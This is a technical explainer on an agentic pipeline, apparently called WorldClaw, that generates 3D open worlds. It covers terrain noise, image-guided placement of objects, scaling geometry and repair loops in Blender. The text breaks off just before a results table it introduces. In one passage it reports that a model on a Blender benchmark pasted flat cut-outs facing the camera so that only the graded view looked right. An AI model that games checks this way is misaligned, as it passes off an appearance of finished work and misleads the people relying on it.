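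Patel's tutorial works in the opposite direction from WorldClaw. It generates elevation first, adds a second noise pattern for moisture, and derives the terrain type from both. High, damp ground becomes snow, and the lowest ground becomes ocean. The terrain type therefore always suits the height, but nobody can choose where the snow goes. WorldClaw starts from the terrain types because the user may have asked for a particular arrangement, which rules based on height and moisture would produce only by luck. One of Tencent's prompts, for example, combines snow-capped mountains, plains, water and a desert in a single village scene.

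Because the terrain relies on one map, a mistake in it affects everything at once. If GPT-Image-2 paints a short patch of rim colour across the canyon's river, the height formula raises the ground there to 140 metres, the program covers it with the rim's rock, and the scattering step adds dry scrub. The result is a natural dam across the canyon. The repair agent could easily miss it because its matching shape, surface and plants make it look convincing.

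A simple check before anything is built could catch the problem by confirming that the river's mask forms one connected piece from one end of the canyon to the other. Guo and colleagues describe no such check.

### From fractal mountains to learned terrain

Most of the ingredients of the height formula are decades old. In the early 1980s, researchers generated mountains by starting with a coarse grid of heights and repeatedly adding points between the existing ones. Each new point got the average height of its neighbours plus a random shift, and the shifts shrank with each round. This produced fractal terrain, which shows similar detail at every scale. But it was equally rugged everywhere, so a valley floor was as rough as a summit.

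*The synthesis and rendering of eroded fractal terrains* (Musgrave, Kolb and Mace, 1989) made the mix of frequencies adjustable from place to place, for example by altitude, to give smooth valleys beneath jagged peaks. It also simulated erosion by water, which cut networks of streams and valleys, and thermal erosion, which piled loose rock at the foot of steep slopes. WorldClaw likewise varies the noise from place to place, with separate settings for each region. Its new contribution is using a language model to choose the settings, starting from a sentence, and an image model to draw the regions.

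Infinigen took the procedural approach much further by building every rock, plant, animal and material from mathematical rules, with 182 generators and about 1,070 adjustable settings (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023, *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation*). Its terrain uses signed distance functions instead of a height field. Each gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface, and its sign shows whether the point is inside the rock. Because these functions cover all of space, the terrain can have caves and overhangs, which WorldClaw's ground cannot have. Infinigen also makes floating islands by joining a mountain to an upside-down one.

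This detail takes a lot of computation. An average Infinigen scene has 16 million polygons, and producing one pair of images took 3.5 hours. Raistrick and colleagues wanted training data for computer vision, so by default the program picks its settings at random. A user can override them in code, but can't type a prompt asking for a canyon with villages on the cliffs.

*MARE* (2026), a simulator for lunar rovers, still uses the old method. It builds moonscapes from smooth large-scale relief, fine roughness, and craters whose depth and rim height are fixed proportions of their radius. In WorldClaw's terms, the craters would be operators.

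Other researchers have replaced part of the formula with trained models. *LandCraft* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system most similar to WorldClaw's terrain stage. A language model, GPT-4o, marks the towns, mountains and lakes with rough boxes and each river with a line. One image generator turns this sketch into a detailed layout map, and a second turns the layout into a height map. Procedural programs then add the trees, streets and buildings. Two example scenes took an average of 1.8 minutes. However, Liu and colleagues trained both generators on 20,000 artificial landscapes made with procedural methods, including Perlin noise, a widely used type of noise that dates from 1985. The models therefore learned from the kind of terrain they replace, and they may struggle with landforms missing from those examples.

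*InfiniteDiffusion* (Goslin, 2025) presents Terrain Diffusion, a system built with real elevation data from around the world. It first generates a coarse map of a planet and then fills in mountain ranges and valleys. It produces the river basins and sharp ridges that simple noise lacks. It also keeps the main practical advantages of noise, because the world is endless and the same starting number always produces the same one. On one consumer graphics card, it makes a new tile of about 46 by 46 kilometres in 0.66 seconds once a neighbouring tile exists. Goslin also used it to replace the built-in terrain generator in the game Minecraft.

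Goslin measured realism with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real terrain; lower is better. Terrain Diffusion scored 14.78. An earlier method, which generates separate tiles and blends them with Perlin noise, scored 186.70. The large difference is between ways of joining tiles, so it does not measure how much worse a formula like WorldClaw's would do.

Terrain Diffusion is also too coarse to build WorldClaw's worlds by itself. Each of its pixels covers 90 metres, so an island one kilometre across would span only about eleven pixels. A model like this could give a large world more natural mountain ranges and river basins, but noise and operators would still have to shape the ground around the huts.

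## Generating objects and placing them on the terrain

The canyon now has walls, a river, boulders and scrub. In its third stage, WorldClaw adds objects that have a function and a particular place, such as huts, canoes and watchtowers. The agent works on one region at a time, first painting the objects, then building them in 3D. The formulas below come from *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*, but the example hut and its measurements are invented.

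### Choosing which regions to fill

A regional planning agent uses the scene specification and the finished terrain to choose where to add objects. It gives priority to regions that still lack objects the plan calls for, provided the ground can support them. In the canyon, it would pick the valley floor and the ledges, where the plan puts the villages, and leave the river and the rim alone. Working only on selected regions saves a lot of work, because the system makes every object separately, and it leaves open country between the villages.

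The agent has to look at the terrain because the planners wrote the specification before the terrain existed. If blending between regions had narrowed the ledges to four metres, huts six metres deep would stick out over the drop. The agent could ask for smaller huts, or it could skip the ledges, in which case the user would lose the cliff villages. Guo and colleagues give the rule for choosing regions but don't say what the agent does when a region the user asked for fails that rule.

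For each chosen region, the agent writes a plan with five fields:

| Field | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | The region | Valley floor, east bank |
| $\phi_r$ | Its function | Fishing village |
| $\mathcal{C}_r^{\text{object}}$ | Kinds of object, how many and how dense | Ten huts, three canoes, one watchtower |
| $\mathbf{p}_r^{\text{spatial}}$ | How objects relate to each other and to the ground | Huts around a clearing; canoes at the water's edge; tower on the highest ground |
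| $\mathbf{p}_r^{\text{appearance}}$ | Look and style | Weathered timber, thatched roofs |

The regional plan can fill in only what the scene specification left open. It still contains no coordinates, so another step must determine where each of the ten huts stands.

### Painting the village into a picture

Language models are bad at arranging objects in 3D. In the Holodeck experiment, GPT-4's coordinates did no better than random placement, and Guo and colleagues report that agents still lack precise control in 3D. An agent adjusting an object may move it much too far. WorldClaw therefore uses an image model to arrange the objects, because it has learned from many pictures how huts line a riverbank and how big a canoe looks beside them.

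The agent first points a camera at the region, renders the bare ground and saves the camera's intrinsics $K_t$ and extrinsics $E_t$. It rewrites the regional plan as a prompt and gives it to GPT-Image-2 along with the render and any concept image. The model returns a composition image, which should show the same view with a village added. Because the model starts from the real terrain, it can put the huts on the level part of the bank and run a path around the boulders.

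OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* reports that GPT-Image-2 took first place on every leaderboard of Image Arena, a site that ranks image models by people's votes, within hours of its release. It led by 242 points in generating images from text. If the site uses the usual Elo scale, people preferred its image to the runner-up's about four times out of five. But WorldClaw needs the model to edit an image without changing the ground, which is a different skill from generating one from text.

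Small disturbances matter because the system later uses the picture to work out positions. Suppose the camera is 20 metres above a flat valley floor, looks straight ahead and has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. Ground 80 metres away then appears $1500 \times 20 / 80 = 375$ pixels below the middle of the picture. If the image model paints a hut there 20 pixels too far to the right, the hut ends up about a metre off. If it paints the hut 20 pixels too high, the foot of the hut lines up with ground 84.5 metres away, so the hut ends up 4.5 metres too far from the camera.

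A newer model may drift less. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a successor that edits more precisely and better preserves the subjects of reference photos.

### Cutting out the objects

The composition image is only a flat guide, and WorldClaw uses SAM 3 to separate the objects in it before turning them into 3D. Guo and colleagues argue that converting the whole picture at once makes it hard to keep each object sharp, separate neighbouring objects and recover their positions.

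*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "thatched hut", and marks the pixels of every match in a picture, with a separate mask for each one. Meta's earlier versions marked one object for each click or box, so somebody had to point at every hut. On the main test, which combines detecting whether the named thing is in the picture with drawing accurate masks, SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier system and about 72.8 for people. It takes 30 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card to process a picture with more than a hundred objects. Meta's *SAM 3.1* update mainly helps with tracking several objects through a video, so it should make little difference here.

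SAM 3 handles only simple phrases. It isn't designed for "the hut that belongs to the chief", but the regional plan already lists kinds of object, and those make suitable phrases. The system can still lose objects that no phrase covers. If GPT-Image-2 adds a cooking fire, for example, and "cooking fire" isn't covered, the fire never reaches the 3D world. Some phrases are also ambiguous. Carion and colleagues mention "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Similarly, "hut" may or may not include the hut's ladder.

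To help find small objects, WorldClaw runs the segmentation model, SAM 3, on the full region image and again on a series of smaller windows. If the image were 2,000 pixels wide and SAM 3 shrank its input to 1,000, a water jar 16 pixels wide would shrink to eight and could easily disappear. In a smaller window, the jar keeps its full size. The windows overlap so that an object cut by the edge of one can appear whole in the next. Large objects may not fit in any window, but SAM 3 can find them in the full image.

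Many objects now have several masks. The program moves the masks back to their places in the full picture and merges those that have the same label and overlap enough. A common measure of overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. If one mask of a hut has 1,000 pixels, another has 900 and they share 850, the overlap is $850/1050 = 0.81$, and they are almost certainly the same hut. A mask of only half the hut, cut off at the edge of an image window, has an overlap of 0.5 with the full mask. If the threshold for merging is higher than that, the program keeps both masks and adds an extra half hut to the village, inside the whole one.

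### From a cut-out to a mesh

Suppose the hut is 150 by 150 pixels in the region image. The program cuts out a 250-by-250-pixel square around it and enlarges the square fourfold, to 1,000 by 1,000, which makes the hut 600 by 600. This lets the next model use its full capacity on one hut, although enlarging the picture doesn't add detail.

SAM 3D turns the crop and its mask into a mesh in two steps. A first model predicts a coarse shape on a 64 by 64 by 64 grid, together with the object's position, size and rotation relative to the camera. A second model refines the shape and adds colour. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3D*, had few photographs with matching 3D shapes to train these models on. They began with 2.7 million synthetic objects, then pasted such objects into photographs so that some partly hid others. Next, they asked people to choose among candidate shapes for objects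 in real photographs, because most people can pick the best of eight 3D models even if they can't make one. Professional artists modelled some of the objects for which every candidate was bad. The team collected about 3.1 million meshes this way.

People preferred SAM 3D's objects to those of rival models by at least five to one. In a comparison with meshes by professional artists, SAM 3D scored 0.234 for matching the surface, against 0.163 for the next best model. The scores are low partly because the test is strict: a point counts as correct only if it lies within half a percent of the object's size, or four centimetres for a hut eight metres tall. The hut SAM 3D generates therefore resembles the painted one but doesn't match it exactly.

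*Cross-Platform Benchmark of Neural 3D Reconstruction for Autonomous Laboratory Robots* (2026) measured 9 to 12 seconds per object on a desktop graphics card. A hundred objects would take 15 to 20 minutes at that rate, although several cards can share the work. WorldClaw reuses meshes for scattered rocks and plants but not for these objects, so ten painted huts require ten reconstructions.

WorldClaw starts with Meta's model for turning pictures into 3D objects, although Tencent has its own, Hunyuan3D. Hunyuan3D removes the background, centres the object and generates a mesh. A second model then paints the mesh from several sides and produces maps of its colour, roughness and metallic areas. *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025) reports the best similarity between shape and input picture among seven models, at 0.321 against 0.320 for the runner-up. In *Hunyuan3D 2.5* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the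 largest shape model has ten billion parameters, and the system won 72% of the time in a user study against three commercial rivals.

The likely reason is that SAM 3D handles clutter better and also estimates how the object sits in front of the camera, whereas Hunyuan3D centres the object and discards its position. Chen and colleagues found the two about equally good on pictures of isolated objects, but Hunyuan3D 2.1 scored only 0.140 on the surface test for objects in real photographs. Meta ran these tests itself and did not include Hunyuan3D 2.5. WorldClaw uses both models, with Hunyuan3D later reworking the meshes that came out badly.

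### Checking the size

SAM 3D estimates size from a single picture, so its mesh may come out too large or too small. WorldClaw checks the size by rendering the mesh with SAM 3D's estimated camera and comparing the result with the crop. It compares $\mathcal{B}$, the area of the smallest upright rectangle around the object divided by the area of the whole picture. In the crop, the hut's rectangle is 600 by 600 pixels and fills 36% of the picture. If the rectangle in the render were 700 by 700, it would fill 49%.

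Area grows with the square of length, so the program has to multiply the size of the mesh by about

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{0.36}{0.49}} \approx 0.86$$

This is only approximate, because the program shrinks the mesh about its centre, and the front wall moves away from the camera as it does so. If the front wall is two units from the camera and the centre is two and a half, the hut ends up filling about 34% of the picture instead of 36%. The program therefore renders again and keeps adjusting $\lambda$ until the difference falls within two limits:

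$$-\epsilon^- \le \mathcal{B}(\text{rendered mesh}) - \mathcal{B}(\text{crop}) \le \epsilon^+$$

The limit is stricter for oversized objects than for undersized ones. With an $\epsilon^-$ of 0.04 and an $\epsilon^+$ of 0.01, for example, the program would accept a hut that fills from 32% to 37% of the picture. Guo and colleagues allow some undersizing because masks have imprecise edges and a single view leaves the exact shape uncertain. If a mask includes a strip of shadow, its rectangle is too big, and a correctly sized hut looks slightly too small by comparison. Oversizing also tends to do more damage in a village, because a hut that is too big may push through its neighbour's wall, while one that is too small leaves a wider path.

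A rectangle captures little of an object's shape, so the check can go wrong. Suppose a hut is 600 pixels wide and 400 tall, and a thin flagpole on the roof brings the total height to 600. SAM 3D may well omit the pole, because each cell of its coarse grid is about 12 centimetres wide on a hut eight metres tall. The mesh then fills only 24% of the picture, and the program enlarges the whole hut by 22% to compensate for the missing pole.

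Comparing the full outlines would catch this error, but an object can look right from the camera and still be in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues tried a more thorough method that compared masks and pixels and adjusted each object's position, rotation and size. The overlap between the outlines rose from 0.51 to 0.65, but the share of objects in nearly the right 3D pose rose only from 75.5% to 76.2%.

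### Two rays to the same hut

At this point the hut's position is defined relative to an imaginary camera, in units unrelated to metres. To place the hut in the canyon, WorldClaw has to relate the enlarged crop to the camera used to view the terrain.

Cropping and enlarging move every pixel in a known way. If the program records that movement as a matrix $A$, the intrinsics of the terrain camera for the crop are

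$$\hat{K} = A K_t$$

Suppose the region image is 2,000 by 1,200 pixels and the top left corner of the crop lies at (1175, 850). Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & -4700 \\ 0 & 4 & -3400 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1500 & 0 & 1000 \\ 0 & 1500 & 600 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6000 & 0 & -700 \\ 0 & 6000 & -1000 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The focal length grows from 1,500 to 6,000 pixels because the picture is four times as large. The last column gives the point straight ahead of the camera. That point was at the center of the region image and now lies outside the crop, above and to the left. The camera hasn't moved, so its extrinsics stay the same.

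WorldClaw now casts two rays. The first starts at SAM 3D's imaginary camera, passes through the centre of the object's picture and hits the mesh at a point $P_o$, at depth $Z_o$, say 2 units. The second starts at the terrain camera and passes through the same spot in the region image, pixel (1300, 975), which is 300 pixels to the right of the middle and 375 below it. For every metre forward, this ray therefore moves $300/1500 = 0.2$ metres to the right and $375/1500 = 0.25$ metres down. The crop gives the same direction, since $(500+700)/6000 = 0.2$ and $(500+1000)/6000 = 0.25$. The camera is 20 metres above the valley floor, so the ray hits the ground at a point $P_t$, at depth $Z_t = 20/0.25 = 80$ metres.

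The remaining unknown is how much to enlarge the hut. An object of height $h$ looks $f_o h / Z_o$ pixels tall to SAM 3D's camera, where $f_o$ is that camera's focal length. Enlarged $s$ times and moved to the terrain, it looks $\hat{f} s h / Z_t$ pixels tall in the crop. The hut should look the same in both, which gives

$$s = \frac{Z_t}{Z_o} \cdot \frac{f_o}{\hat{f}}$$

With $f_o$ at 1,200 pixels and $\hat{f}$ at 6,000,

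$$s = \frac{80}{2} \times \frac{1200}{6000} = 8$$

A hut one unit tall becomes eight metres tall. This matches the region image, which has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. At a distance of 80 metres, an eight-metre hut should be $1500 \times 8 / 80 = 150$ pixels tall in that image, which is the height of the painted hut. If the program had used 1,500 instead of the crop's focal length of 6,000, the hut would have been 32 metres tall.

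One matrix then carries out the whole move:

$$T_{\text{place}} = \begin{bmatrix} sR & P_t - sRP_o \\ \mathbf{0}^{\mathsf T} & 1 \end{bmatrix} T_{l2c}$$

$T_{l2c}$ puts the mesh in front of SAM 3D's camera, and $R$ rotates it from the camera's axes to the terrain's. The top right entry shifts the hut so that $P_o$ lands on $P_t$.

### Sliding the hut until it touches the ground

If the system follows the published formula literally, the lower half of the hut is underground. The ray went through the middle of the painted hut, but the terrain has no hut in it, so the ray continued to the ground behind. The formula therefore puts $P_o$, a point halfway up the front wall, at ground level.

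WorldClaw can correct this with a final search. It slides the hut along the terrain camera's ray and resizes it in proportion, so that the hut always looks the same from the camera. At each step, it divides the hut's mesh into small cubes and measures what share of the bottom ones touch the terrain. The search stops when that share reaches a set threshold. If no position reaches the threshold, WorldClaw keeps the best one it found.

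In the example, the base of the painted hut is 450 pixels below the middle of the picture. On this valley floor, that row of pixels shows ground $1500 \times 20/450 = 66.7$ metres away. Moving the hut forward to that distance puts its base on the ground and shrinks it to 6.7 metres, though it still covers 150 pixels. Contact with the ground thus resolves the earlier ambiguity between a small hut nearby and a large one far away, which can look identical.

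Guo and colleagues present the search as a remedy for slight floating caused by imperfect meshes and depth estimates, but in this example it has to move the hut 13 metres. A steeper view would require a smaller correction, because a ray descending at 45 degrees through the middle of the same hut overshoots its foot by only about three metres. The result also depends heavily on what the program counts as contact. If buried cubes counted, the half-buried hut would pass at once and stay eight metres tall.

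Chen and colleagues say that SAM 3D predicts objects one at a time and that they did not train it to reason about contact, stability or objects passing through each other. *Pi-HOC* (2026) reports the same weakness in scenes with people, whose hands often float just short of the things they hold. Its solution resembles WorldClaw's search. A separate model predicts which surfaces should touch, and a program then adjusts the bodies until those surfaces meet, while keeping the bodies' outlines close to the picture.

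### Pixels and perspective

The scale formula assumes that pixels are square, so that one focal length serves for both width and height. This assumption fails if the image model returns a picture with different proportions and a program stretches it to fit. Stretching only the width by 10%, for example, would make every hut either too wide or too short. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page, the model supports flexible image sizes, so the agent can avoid this problem by requesting a picture with the same proportions as the render.

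The formula also assumes that perspective affects all of an object equally, which is only roughly true. SAM 3D's imaginary camera stands close to the hut. If the front wall is two units away and the back wall three, an edge one unit wide looks 600 pixels wide at the front and 400 at the back. After the first placement, the walls are 80 and 88 metres from the terrain camera, so the back edge looks about 545 pixels wide in the crop. The front of the hut matches the painting, but the far edge of the roof is too wide. Few people would notice this on a hut, but the far end of a longhouse 40 metres deep would be plainly wrong, and no single value of $s$ could correct both ends.

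### The side nobody painted

The composition image shows each hut from one direction, so SAM 3D has to generate the hidden sides, and the results are usually plausible. In the laboratory test of single pictures, the hidden sides resembled those of the real objects and tended to be symmetrical, but the details were less reliable. A centrifuge bucket with seven openings gained extra ones, and a plate with rows of small wells had the wrong number of wells. Such errors could make a laboratory robot miss a hole, but they matter less in a village, where the result might be an extra window on a hut.

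SAM 3D adds colour without using its estimate of which way the object faces, and Chen and colleagues found that it occasionally turns the pattern on a symmetrical object to the wrong side. The door of a round hut could therefore face the river in the painting but the cliff in the finished world.

WorldClaw's published method uses one picture of each object, but more views would help. Hunyuan3D 2.5 can also work from four, so an image model could first paint the sides and back of an important building, though the four pictures would have to be consistent with each other.

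### Houses that hide each other

Many houses in a village stand partly behind others. SAM 3 marks only the visible pixels, but SAM 3D, which was trained on partly hidden objects, tries to reconstruct the whole house. The size check can then make the house too small, and this error is more likely when SAM 3D reconstructs the hidden part well. Suppose the house in front hides the left half of the one behind. The visible part is 300 pixels wide and 600 tall in the crop and fills 18% of it, while the completed mesh is 600 by 600 and fills 36%. The program then scales the mesh by a factor of $\sqrt{0.18/0.36}$, or 0.71.

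The two houses may also overlap. The picture shows little of the front house's depth, and if SAM 3D makes it three metres too deep, its back wall may pass through the house behind. The search for ground contact would not detect the overlap, since both houses stand on the ground.

Objects that wind around each other are harder still. *SAM3D-Part* (2026), which describes a related method for extracting parts of objects, shows a statue wrapped in vines. A flat mask doesn't show which vines pass in front and which behind, so the method may attach pieces to the wrong layer or break one part into fragments. It also loses the thinnest stems. A canyon hut covered in creepers could have the same problems.

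An alternative is to generate neighbouring objects together, as a model called MIDI does. Guo and colleagues cite it for modelling how objects interact. SAM 3D is limited by working on one object at a time, but it was far more accurate in Meta's test on scenes with about 30 objects. It placed 77% of them with an error of no more than a tenth of their size, compared with 2% for MIDI.

### A tower on a steep slope

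If the regional plan puts a watchtower six metres wide on a hillside that rises three metres for every four horizontal metres, the ground under the tower's uphill edge is 4.5 metres higher than under its downhill edge. A flat base can't touch the ground everywhere at any position along the ray. Even if the program counts every cube within 25 centimetres of the ground as touching, only about 11% of the base is in contact at the best position. The search keeps that position, with one side of the tower buried and the other in the air, and leaves the problem to the repair stage, which can reshape the ground. The result is better if GPT-Image-2 painted a stepped stone foundation and SAM 3 included it in the mask, because the mesh then has a base that fits the slope.

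The tower may also lean. In Meta's tests, SAM 3D's rotations were wrong by an average of 15 degrees on one set of objects and 21 on another. An error around the vertical axis would only make the tower face slightly the wrong way, but a 15-degree tilt would move the top of a 20-metre tower about five metres sideways.

A tower on the canyon's rim is the worst case for the two rays. If the camera is at about the same height, the ray through the middle of the tower passes over the rim and may hit nothing until the opposite wall, 400 metres away. The formula then places the tower on the far side of the canyon and, if it covers 150 pixels, makes it 40 metres tall. The search has to move it all the way back to the rim. If the middle of the tower stands against the sky, the ray never meets the terrain. Raising the camera so that it looks down on the rim avoids both problems, but the picture then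 shows more of the tower's roof and less of its walls, so SAM 3D has to fill in more of the building.

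## Finding and repairing faults

WorldClaw uses refinement loops to correct faults such as the half-buried watchtower. One loop corrects the bare terrain before WorldClaw adds any huts, and another corrects the objects and the ground beneath them. The repairs described here come from *Agentic 3D Open-World Generation at Scale*, but the canyon's measurements are again invented.

### Rounds of rendering and editing

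In the terrain loop, the agent renders the land from a fixed set of viewpoints. It inspects the shape of the ground, the materials, and the scattered rocks and plants. It also checks the lighting and render settings, since a sun that is too bright can make grass look wrong. It then edits whatever seems to cause the fault and renders again.

In the object loop, the agent works through a queue of diagnostic renders and status reports, one object at a time. It judges each object's pose, size and mesh by the type of object and its surroundings. After each correction, it makes a new render and updates the report. Once it has dealt with every object, it turns to the places where the objects touch the ground.

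The agent stops when the checks pass or when it reaches a set number of rounds, so a finished world may contain faults that the agent found but didn't fix. Guo and colleagues don't publish the limit or how often WorldClaw reaches it. *Agentic RSR* (2026), a paper on a system that rebuilds real scenes for training robots, gives some idea of how often an agent can run out of rounds. In one experiment, the model GPT-5.6 Sol had up to ten rounds per scene and passed the visual check on 10 of 18 scenes. One scene passed after a single round, while others still failed after all ten.

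Whether a scene passes also depends on what checks it. *Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes among agents that assess their own work, separate critics, and programs that test exact conditions, such as whether two parts touch. WorldClaw's agent inspects the scene it has just edited. If it misjudges a canoe on a roof as correctly placed, it will probably repeat the mistake in every round.

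### How the agent operates Blender

The agent works in Blender through BlenderMCP, an open-source project. Its listing, *blender mcp*, describes an add-on that runs inside Blender and a separate server that connects Blender to the agent through the Model Context Protocol. The add-on opens a socket, a channel through which programs exchange messages.

Nous Research's *Blender MCP*, a guide to using the same add-on with another agent, shows that each of these messages names a command and its settings in a plain text format. For example, `get_scene_info` returns a list of what is in the scene, and `execute_code` runs any Blender Python code the agent sends. Blender replies with a result or an error message that gives the reason.

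To lower a floating hut by 40 centimetres, the agent could look up the hut's name, send a line of code that subtracts 0.4 from its height, and ask for a new render. Because the agent can write its own code, it doesn't need a ready-made command for every repair, but its mistakes can also do more damage. Blender would report success even if the code selected every object whose name begins with "hut" and lowered the whole village.

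### Correcting the terrain

When the terrain agent edits elevations, blending, textures, rocks or plants, it can affect a whole region. These wide effects do little harm at this stage because the region has no huts yet.

Suppose there is an unwanted two-metre step where the valley floor meets a gravel bank. The agent can widen the blending strip or bring the two base elevations closer together. Either edit changes one number, and the program then recalculates the ground.

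Some faults can't be fixed by changing a parameter. If a program projects a texture onto the terrain from directly above, the pattern stretches on steep ground. On a canyon wall with a slope of 53 degrees, it stretches uphill by a factor of $1/\cos 53^\circ$, or about 1.7. Reducing the texture's scale makes the pattern smaller but leaves it just as stretched. The agent has to project the texture from the side or replace it with a procedural material.

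### Correcting an object

An object with the wrong size or pose needs only a new placement, so the agent leaves the mesh alone. When the agent rotates an object, the pivot point matters. If a 20-metre tower leans by 15 degrees, turning it upright around its middle moves the base about 2.6 metres sideways, while turning it around its base keeps the base in place.

When the mesh itself is poor, the agent has Hunyuan3D rebuild it from SAM 3D's size-corrected coarse mesh and the enlarged picture of the object. The coarse mesh sets the overall shape, so a round hut is less likely to turn out square. The picture supplies the details and colours. The new mesh keeps the old one's placement, so WorldClaw doesn't have to repeat the work with the two rays.

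This replacement works well only if the old and new meshes sit in the same position within their own coordinates. Suppose the hut is one unit tall in those coordinates and 6.7 metres tall in the canyon. If Hunyuan3D puts the floor 0.03 units lower than SAM 3D did, the replacement sinks 20 centimetres into the ground. The later contact check should detect this.

A better-looking mesh may also be less accurate. *GATOR* (2026) describes an agent that spends ten minutes repairing a generated object. The agent added the lattice railing to a bus, gave a chair its missing legs and removed parts of other objects that had fused with a desk. The repairs hardly changed the average accuracy of the shapes on most benchmarks and slightly reduced it on one, HANDAL.

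### Adjusting the object and the ground together

The last repair changes an object and the ground beneath it at the same time. The agent can raise, lower or partly bury the object, and can raise, lower, flatten or smooth the ground to fit the object's base. The right combination depends on the object. A boulder can sink half a metre without looking odd, but sinking a hut that far would bury the bottom of its door.

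The watchtower needs a platform. The ground under it rises 4.5 metres from one edge to the other, so a level platform at the middle height requires a cut 2.25 metres deep on the uphill side and a bank just as high on the downhill side. The agent then has to join the platform to the hillside, which rises 0.75 metres for every metre. If it reshapes a strip three metres wide around the tower, the uphill bank has to climb

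$$2.25 + 0.75 \times 3 = 4.5 \text{ m}$$

over those three metres, at an angle of 56 degrees. With a strip nine metres wide, the bank climbs nine metres over nine, at 45 degrees. The wider strip looks more natural, but it might reach under a neighbouring hut.

Guo and colleagues restrict these edits to the area that supports the object, to preserve the surrounding land. The neighbouring huts may already have passed their checks, and moving the ground beneath them would create new faults. If the agent closed a gap under one hut by raising the base elevation of the whole valley floor by half a metre, the floor would bury the bottom half-metre of every other hut.

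### Common faults and their repairs

WorldClaw's published method includes most of the repairs in this table. The causes are likely ones, given how the earlier steps work.

| Visible fault | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A house floats | SAM 3D misjudged its shape or distance, or the slope is too steep for a flat base | Lower the house, raise the ground beneath it, or do both |
| A cart is half buried | The search for ground contact stopped too low, or the ground has a bump there | Raise the cart and flatten the ground under its wheels |
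| Two regions meet in a sudden step | The blending strip is too narrow, or the base elevations are too far apart | Widen the strip or change an elevation |
| A texture looks stretched | The program laid it on a steep slope from above | Project it from the side or use a procedural material |
| A texture looks blurred or its pattern is too large | One image covers too much ground | Reduce the texture's scale |
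| A cart is taller than a house | The size check compared a whole mesh with a partly hidden object | Resize the cart around its base |
| A tower leans | SAM 3D misjudged its rotation | Turn it upright around its base |
| Carvings look melted | The first mesh is too coarse | Rebuild the mesh with Hunyuan3D |

Different scenes can produce the same render. A house that seems to float may stand on a thin post that the render barely shows, and lowering the house would push the post into the ground. The agent can avoid this by checking the position of the mesh's lowest point in Blender before it moves anything.

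### Mistakes in the agent's code

Most of these repairs are programs, and they can contain the same kinds of mistake in scale and numbers as the plan. For example, an agent that uses centimetres may enter 450 for the height of a hut in a scene measured in metres. An agent may also set the noise frequency so high that gentle hills become spikes.

Material nodes are especially easy to connect incorrectly. A normal map stores directions as colours, mostly shades of blue and violet. If the agent connects it to the surface colour input, the program runs without an error, but the sandstone turns violet. Blender's programming interface is also difficult for current language models, according to Guo and colleagues.

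Code that fails to run is the easier problem, because the error message points to the fault. *InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind WorldClaw's agents, by having it write Blender code for 100 objects. When the model had a single attempt, 85% of the programs ran. When it could run the code, look at the result and make corrections, 99% ran. The 99% figure doesn't measure how many objects looked right.

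Agents also tend to move an object too far when they adjust its position, but a record of earlier attempts helps. VIGA, an agent that rebuilds pictures as Blender scenes, once fixed a basketball that cut into a table by comparing its attempts at heights of 0.8 and 0.7 and settling on 0.75. Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* that an agent without this record would swing back and forth between wrong positions.

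Calculating object positions avoids much of the problem. In InfiniDream, which builds outdoor scenes, a language model chooses only what kind of surface an object needs and how it should rest there, and a program calculates the coordinates. For 95% of objects, the gap or overlap with the ground was at most 0.15 metres, compared with 0.54 metres when an agent placed the same objects by itself. Most of the difference probably comes from the rules for seating objects on the ground, since the figure rose to 0.48 metres when Huang and colleagues removed only those rules. WorldClaw also calculates its first placements, so its agent starts much closer to a correct layout than one that begins with an empty field.

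An undo step would limit the damage from a bad edit. VIGA has one, and Guo and colleagues don't mention one for WorldClaw.

### Faults outside the chosen views

An agent that relies on renders can repair only the faults visible in them. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 20-centimetre gap under a hut is 15 pixels tall from 20 metres away, but less than one pixel tall from the opposite rim, 400 metres away. If both cameras face the front of the hut, a gap at the back doesn't appear in either picture.

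The camera that WorldClaw used to place the hut is a particularly bad choice for checking its position. The search for ground contact resizes the hut in such a way that, from this camera, a hut 13 metres too far away looks the same as one in the right place, apart from any contact with the ground. A side view would show the error. Guo and colleagues mention predefined and diagnostic viewpoints but give no rule for choosing them.

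*BlenderWorld* (2026) tests agents on recreating reference pictures in Blender. In one extreme case, GPT-6 Astra had to include two people, so it cut them out of the reference and pasted each onto a flat panel facing the camera. They looked right in the submitted view but disappeared when viewed from the side. WorldClaw's huts are full meshes, so they wouldn't disappear, but the case shows that one good view is weak evidence that a 3D scene is built correctly.

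One remedy is to let the agent choose its own views. VIGA's agent can zoom, move the camera, focus on an object and hide whatever stands in front of it. This requires a model that uses the camera well. The older GPT-4o often didn't move the camera far enough to see the whole scene, so it couldn't complete most of the complex reconstructions. Yin and colleagues used GPT-5 for their long demonstrations.

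A program can also measure the gap under every hut without a camera. *SimWorlds* (2026) describes a system for building moving scenes. Removing that system's programmed checks lowered its score for structural correctness from 0.97 to 0.87, and its score for appearance from 0.87 to 0.84. Removing the staged construction, and with it the review after each stage, reduced appearance more, to 0.76, while structural correctness fell to 0.92. WorldClaw checks for collisions and support, but Guo and colleagues don't explain whether a program measures them or the agent judges them visually.

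### How much refinement helps in other systems

Guo and colleagues publish no comparison of WorldClaw with and without its loops, so the best evidence comes from similar systems. In VIGA's tests, GPT-4o edited Blender scenes to match a target picture, either in a single attempt, with BlenderAlchemy (a loop that has no memory), or with VIGA. The scores run from 0 to 5.

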